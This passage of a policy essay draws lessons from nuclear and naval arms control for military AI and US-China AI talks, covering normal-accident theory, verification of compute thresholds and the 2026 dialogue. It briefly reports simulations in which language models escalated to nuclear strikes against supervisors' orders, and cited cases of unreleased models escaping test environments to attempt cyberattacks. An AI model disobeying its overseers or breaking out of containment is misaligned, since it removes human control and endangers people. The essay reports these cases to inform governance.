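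Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Maas cites. In one of his cases, from the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Officers there contacted Duluth, learned of the mistake, and sent a car racing towards the runway to stop the aircraft. Maas also cites a 1969 memorandum by Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer, on a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Jones concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

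Many military AI systems have both of Perrow's properties. Developers cannot fully predict how a neural network will respond to unfamiliar input, and it responds in a fraction of a second. If two hostile forces both deploy such systems, nobody will have tested how they behave together. A human supervisor who sees only what the software displays and has seconds to approve it does not solve this problem. The officers at Volk Field, by contrast, had time to call someone outside their own alarm system.

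Experiments with language models give this some support. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of rival nations while another model worked out the consequences. The available actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks, although peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, simulated agents disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and a bad choice by one model is an ordinary fault, not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. But the studies show why good behaviour in most test runs is weak evidence that a model won't make a rare and disastrous error.

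However, no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and some scholars of organisations conclude that drills, discipline and overlapping safeguards work. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a believer can count every near miss as confirmation and dismiss years without accidents as luck. Sagan replies that some near misses ended well for reasons nobody had planned. This discredits any promise of perfect safety, but it doesn't show that human control is of little use, since a supervisor who stops most errors is worth having even if some get through.

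Maas's conclusion still poses a problem for the UN talks. His argument about norms encourages diplomats to make meaningful human control a binding norm, but even if they succeed, much of the accident risk could remain.

### Maas since 2019, and the question of companies

Maas has since looked for precedents beyond nuclear weapons. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, covers promising technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. In a 2023 chapter, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke described six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

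Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, finds reasons for both optimism and pessimism in past arms control. According to Chesterman, Maas doubts that states can ban AI techniques, because they also have civilian uses, and prefers to regulate capabilities. Maas thinks that bans on particular uses have a better record, and that a ban on AI in nuclear command is gaining support. He still expects expert communities to create norms, but now through small, informal, like-minded groups, even if the rules become more fragmented.

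Chesterman objects that this takes time, and that Maas says too little about who holds the power. A few companies decide what advanced AI systems to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. Governments can still constrain them, as the United States has done with export controls on chips, but Chesterman doubts that they will do so towards a common end. The objection about power matters less for weapons than for AI in general, because governments are the customers and their armies decide whether to connect a model to a missile.

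### Scharre and Lamberth's test

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and Megan Lamberth compared many more kinds of weapon in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Their cases range from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They counted an attempt as a success if states held back in developing, building, deploying or using the weapon, whether under a treaty or an unspoken understanding. Many cases fell between success and failure. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked very well so far, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked with some violations. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed in wartime, when they proved hard to obey.

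Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference by desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its horror, in which they include indiscriminate killing, needless suffering and the danger of destabilising a crisis. They find that military value matters most, as did two earlier studies by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Feasibility depends on how clear the line is between what is allowed and what is banned, whether states can comply in practice and verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to agree.

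The naval and nuclear treaties show a weakness in this method. It records whether states held back, but not whether they would have done so without an agreement. Military value is also easier to judge in hindsight, so analysts may be tempted to rate a weapon as useless because states gave it up.

The table applies the test to a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The ratings are rough judgments and do not come from Scharre and Lamberth.

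| Factor | A ban on AI launch decisions |
|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low for most states; higher for one that fears a first strike could kill its leaders |
| Horror or instability avoided | Extreme, since one error could start a nuclear war |
| Clear line | Clear for the launch order; unclear for software that issues warnings or recommends options |
| Ability to comply | High, since people already make the decision |
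| Verification | Very poor, since the software sits inside the most secret military networks |
| States needed | Nine |

The prospects are good on this test despite the poor verification, and governments have made some progress. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. But governments may be giving up little with these promises because, as with many Cold War agreements, they would be banning something that few of them want. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else, and China's command rules reserve them for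 the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

Software that informs the launch decision is a harder case. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's programme for linking its command networks relies on AI to analyse information for commanders, and that one of its aims is to include nuclear command and communications. A false warning from such a system could mislead a president who still fully controlled the launch order. This software has more military value, the line between permitted and banned uses is blurred, and verification is no better, so the prospects for arms control look much worse by Scharre and Lamberth's test.

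Some critics reject any limits on military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. This is a claim about what Scharre and Lamberth call military value. It is plausible for AI in general, but the value of handing the launch decision to AI is far more doubtful.

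### The Baruch Plan and the charge of false equivalence

In their 2021 study of the failed Baruch Plan, which Hatz summarises, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe the years just after the Second World War as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. The shock of the bomb made people take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and excessive secrecy. They think the secrecy damaged trust between the powers and the quality of debate inside government. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz also covers, think the Soviets rejected the plan because they believed it would cement American dominance. This explanation fits the timing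 better, since Stalin's crash programme was already under way. A shock from AI might likewise make radical plans respectable in the leading country without making them attractive to a country that is behind.

Hatz responds to critics who say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare by arguing that much of the research she reviewed does not depend on close similarity, because finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a useful lesson. This is a fair defence of the research, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to copy a particular treaty, since the differences then matter a great deal.

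McNamara's paper, subtitled *Transferable lessons or false equivalence?*, takes a position between the two. He thinks a global treaty could in theory stigmatise the most dangerous uses of AI, but governments would struggle to agree on which those are. He therefore recommends a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps pressing the others to match it. The withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 are an encouraging precedent. McNamara suggests that the European Union might go first, partly because it cares less about military advantage than the United States, China or Russia. But Bush and Gorbachev each had thousands of weapons to withdraw, and Hughes could offer to scrap a fleet that his rivals feared. The European Union is behind the United States and China in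 AI, so its restraint would give them little reason to follow.

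## Proposals to limit advanced AI and the US-China talks of 2026

An agreement to limit advanced AI would have to bind the United States and China, and each would want to check that the other was complying. Daley, who studied the test ban dispute for its bearing on AI, thinks compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, would be the simplest thing to monitor. Training a model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. The data centres that hold the chips are hard to hide, as battleships were, because they are large and use a great deal of electricity.

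### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

To judge whether such monitoring could work, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of three types of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and test bans. The strongest verification system in wide use for each type has had no known major failure. These systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and the network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each, such as developing a banned type of missile, and all of them were detected. Weaker earlier systems did worse, and under the older safeguards the IAEA repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although none of the programmes it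 missed produced a weapon.

This is a good record, but it rests on a handful of cases and would not include violations that nobody discovered. The inspectors also had help from national intelligence agencies. Baker concludes that the IAEA relies on the agencies' tips to find secret sites, and that nothing could replace those tips. AI inspectors would probably need the same help to find a hidden data centre.

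Baker is cautiously optimistic about one narrow case, training models on thousands of specialised chips that have a built-in verification mechanism. With enough preparation, he argues, the main obstacles would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments might have to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, and the IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was only about $150 million. The lack of precedent matters less if governments start small, as the superpowers did when they opened intermediate-range missiles to inspectors before long-range ones. Baker wants two things ready in advance: a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what they are computing, and a limited first system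 that governments could expand quickly.

Baker counts an obstacle as manageable if at least one nuclear system overcame something as difficult. This test is lenient because an AI agreement would have to overcome all the obstacles at once.

### Access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think that arms control is rare because of a trade-off in monitoring. One side needs to see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in an arms race or a war. The two can agree only if some level of access would expose cheating without endangering the inspected country.

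That level existed for missile silos, because satellites could count them without anyone going inside. It may not exist for biological weapons. Daley uses Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents and may sit in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. Anyone can see the building, but the chips inside may be used by a chatbot company one month and an intelligence agency the next.

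Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and would ban any such run that was not declared and monitored. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask for access if it found discrepancies. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get warning of what the other was training. Daley thinks both might want that warning if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

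Daley gives three warnings about such an agreement, all drawn from earlier work on arms control. The first is based on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its compute and which sites do national security work. Daley therefore wants monitoring that can separate proof of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country check what the monitors kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state.

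Another risk is that better monitoring tools also make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use. Governments would also have to consider what future AI systems might extract from records the other side had stored.

Finally, Daley warns that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is enough, using an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work in practice was uncertain. Opponents of a full test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over how small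 a secret training run monitors must be able to detect.

He fears that these problems will make each other worse. A government worried about spies restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the government worry more about spies. On this view, better monitoring can make agreement harder to reach. The test ban talks offer some evidence against this, because better instruments helped persuade Washington to ask for fewer inspections. But a log of chip use could reveal much more than a seismometer, which picks up little except tremors.

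Joint technical work could begin before governments agree on anything. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later went into the 1996 test ban treaty. He adds that the work on AI cannot take that long. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), a post in Ankit Panda's newsletter on nuclear weapons, also recommends preparing now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

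### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Unlike the limits on battleships, a fixed compute threshold also gradually stops covering the models it was meant to include, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Suppose negotiators set the threshold at the compute needed to train a model that can carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and that this amount then halves every year (an invented rate). A developer would need half the threshold after one year, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three, so it could train the dangerous model without declaring anything. If the requirement halves every *h* years, the share of the original threshold needed after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*). With halving every eight months, the share after three years would be about one twenty-third.

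Negotiators could lower the threshold over time, as Baker suggests, but they would have to keep pace with the fall in the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If they halved the threshold every two years while the compute needed halved every year, then after four years the threshold would be a quarter of its original level and the compute needed would be a sixteenth. A threshold that fell faster would cover many more training runs, including harmless ones, and each would need monitoring. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by giving it more compute while it works on a problem.

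A threshold would still be useful for Daley's purpose. The leading companies tend to train their best models with as much compute as they can get, so a high threshold would continue to give warning of the largest runs. It would be much less useful for preventing anyone from obtaining a particular dangerous ability.

### Whether the United States needs a longer lead first

Even perfect monitoring would not give the two governments a reason to agree. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under Biden, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that a deal is extremely unlikely for now. He says rivals have signed bilateral limits on strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal in the weapons that matter most, or after one of them had decided that it could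 not win. He cites SALT I as an example of the first case and the INF Treaty as an example of the second. Gorbachev gave up 1,846 missiles for 846 American ones because he had concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the race. China is in neither position, since McGuire estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead and says that Beijing still believes it can overtake them.

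In an earlier piece, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire proposed tightening export controls until the American lead in AI grew from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would be too afraid of being caught and punished to cheat.

China has far less compute than the United States. McGuire expected it to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in the year he was writing. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them in through other countries or renting them through cloud services. McGuire's controls would close those routes, but he does not show how that would produce a lead of 18 or 24 months.

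The naval treaty of 1922 is a partial counterexample to McGuire's rule that no bilateral agreement between unequal states has ever made the leader cede its overall strategic advantage. The United States was best placed to win the building race, and Hughes came close to ceding that advantage by accepting equality with Britain and a 5:3 ratio over Japan. The treaty is technically outside the rule because five countries signed it. More importantly, the American lead consisted largely of unfinished ships that Congress might never have paid for, and Japan accepted the lower figure because its navy knew it could not win a race, as McGuire's rule predicts. The case shows that a leader will sometimes trade a future advantage for a limit, but not that a country will accept second place while it still hopes to lead.

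The United States also risked less by agreeing to limits in 1922 than it would by agreeing to limits on AI. Battleships took years to build, so it would have had time to respond to cheating. If a country with an eight-month lead in AI stopped work and discovered after four months that its rival had continued, it would have lost half its lead.

Other cases give McGuire's plan less support. The American monopoly on the bomb did not persuade Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan, and the Cuban Missile Crisis made the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons faster. A wide lead produces a deal only if the weaker side gives up hope of catching up, and nobody can be sure in advance that it will. Such a deal also may not last. Japan left the naval treaty system once its officers stopped believing that the United States would outbuild them.

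By contrast, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They wrote after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They still want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress, but in order to secure a slowdown that binds both countries. McGuire would use that pressure to secure the lead before bargaining begins. Goldstein and Salib's approach is closer to Harding's in 1921, when he was ready to build the ships if the talks failed and to scrap them if they succeeded. It gives China more reason to sign, but it would require American leaders to give up an advantage that many of them consider vital.

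Dodge and Hochberg oppose any agreement. They think China favours international controls on AI because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They think it also favours controls because it intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties as precedents. McGuire describes Beijing as deeply sceptical of arms control. Both accounts could be true if China's leaders like talks and new institutions but do not want limits on their own development. The objection that China would join only for its own advantage is weak, because Hughes, Katō and Gorbachev all did the same.

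Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. This is a strong argument against rules on how people use a model, but a much weaker one against Daley's scheme, which would monitor training. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, which would not require Beijing's consent. But someone would still have to track where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on these supplies for another five to ten years. If that is right, the American bargaining position may be stronger now than it will be later, which is a reason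 to negotiate early.

### The dialogue, the incident channel and the chip rule

The two governments have so far agreed to talk. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to the United States in late September 2026, they decided to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

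Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they have no verification or enforcement. She is right, and this helps explain why the two sides could agree on them without parity and without either conceding the race. The hotline of 1963 was also a confidence-building measure.

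The AI channel will be harder to use than the hotline. Khrushchev and Kennedy knew what their own forces were doing, but an AI incident may begin inside a private company. Goldstein and Salib mention several cases in which unreleased models at AI companies broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. A government can warn its rival about such an event only if the company promptly reports it. The warning would also reveal something about what the model can do and how badly its developer had secured it, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to warnings too.

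Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They find that the United States and China can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries were to share methods for testing advanced models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still listed the talks as due, and neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what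 would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the talks have taken place since.

The two governments sound most alike on human control. According to the Chinese account of the September summit, AI "must be kept under human control", and Bessent expected the two sides to exchange ideas on keeping human judgment in command. Lonergan thinks the Chinese wording echoes the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Extending that understanding to other military decisions would be much harder. McGuire doubts that both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI in any other military capability. If Maas is right about accidents, a promise of human control would also leave much of the danger in place.

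Meanwhile, the United States has increased the pressure. On November 19, while Trump was in Shenzhen, a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them, one of the loopholes that McGuire wanted closed.

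The rule could make the dialogue harder. McGuire recalls that when the two governments discussed AI in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He wants export controls kept out of the new dialogue. That would avoid a repeat of 2024 but stop American negotiators from offering to relax the rule in return for limits on AI.
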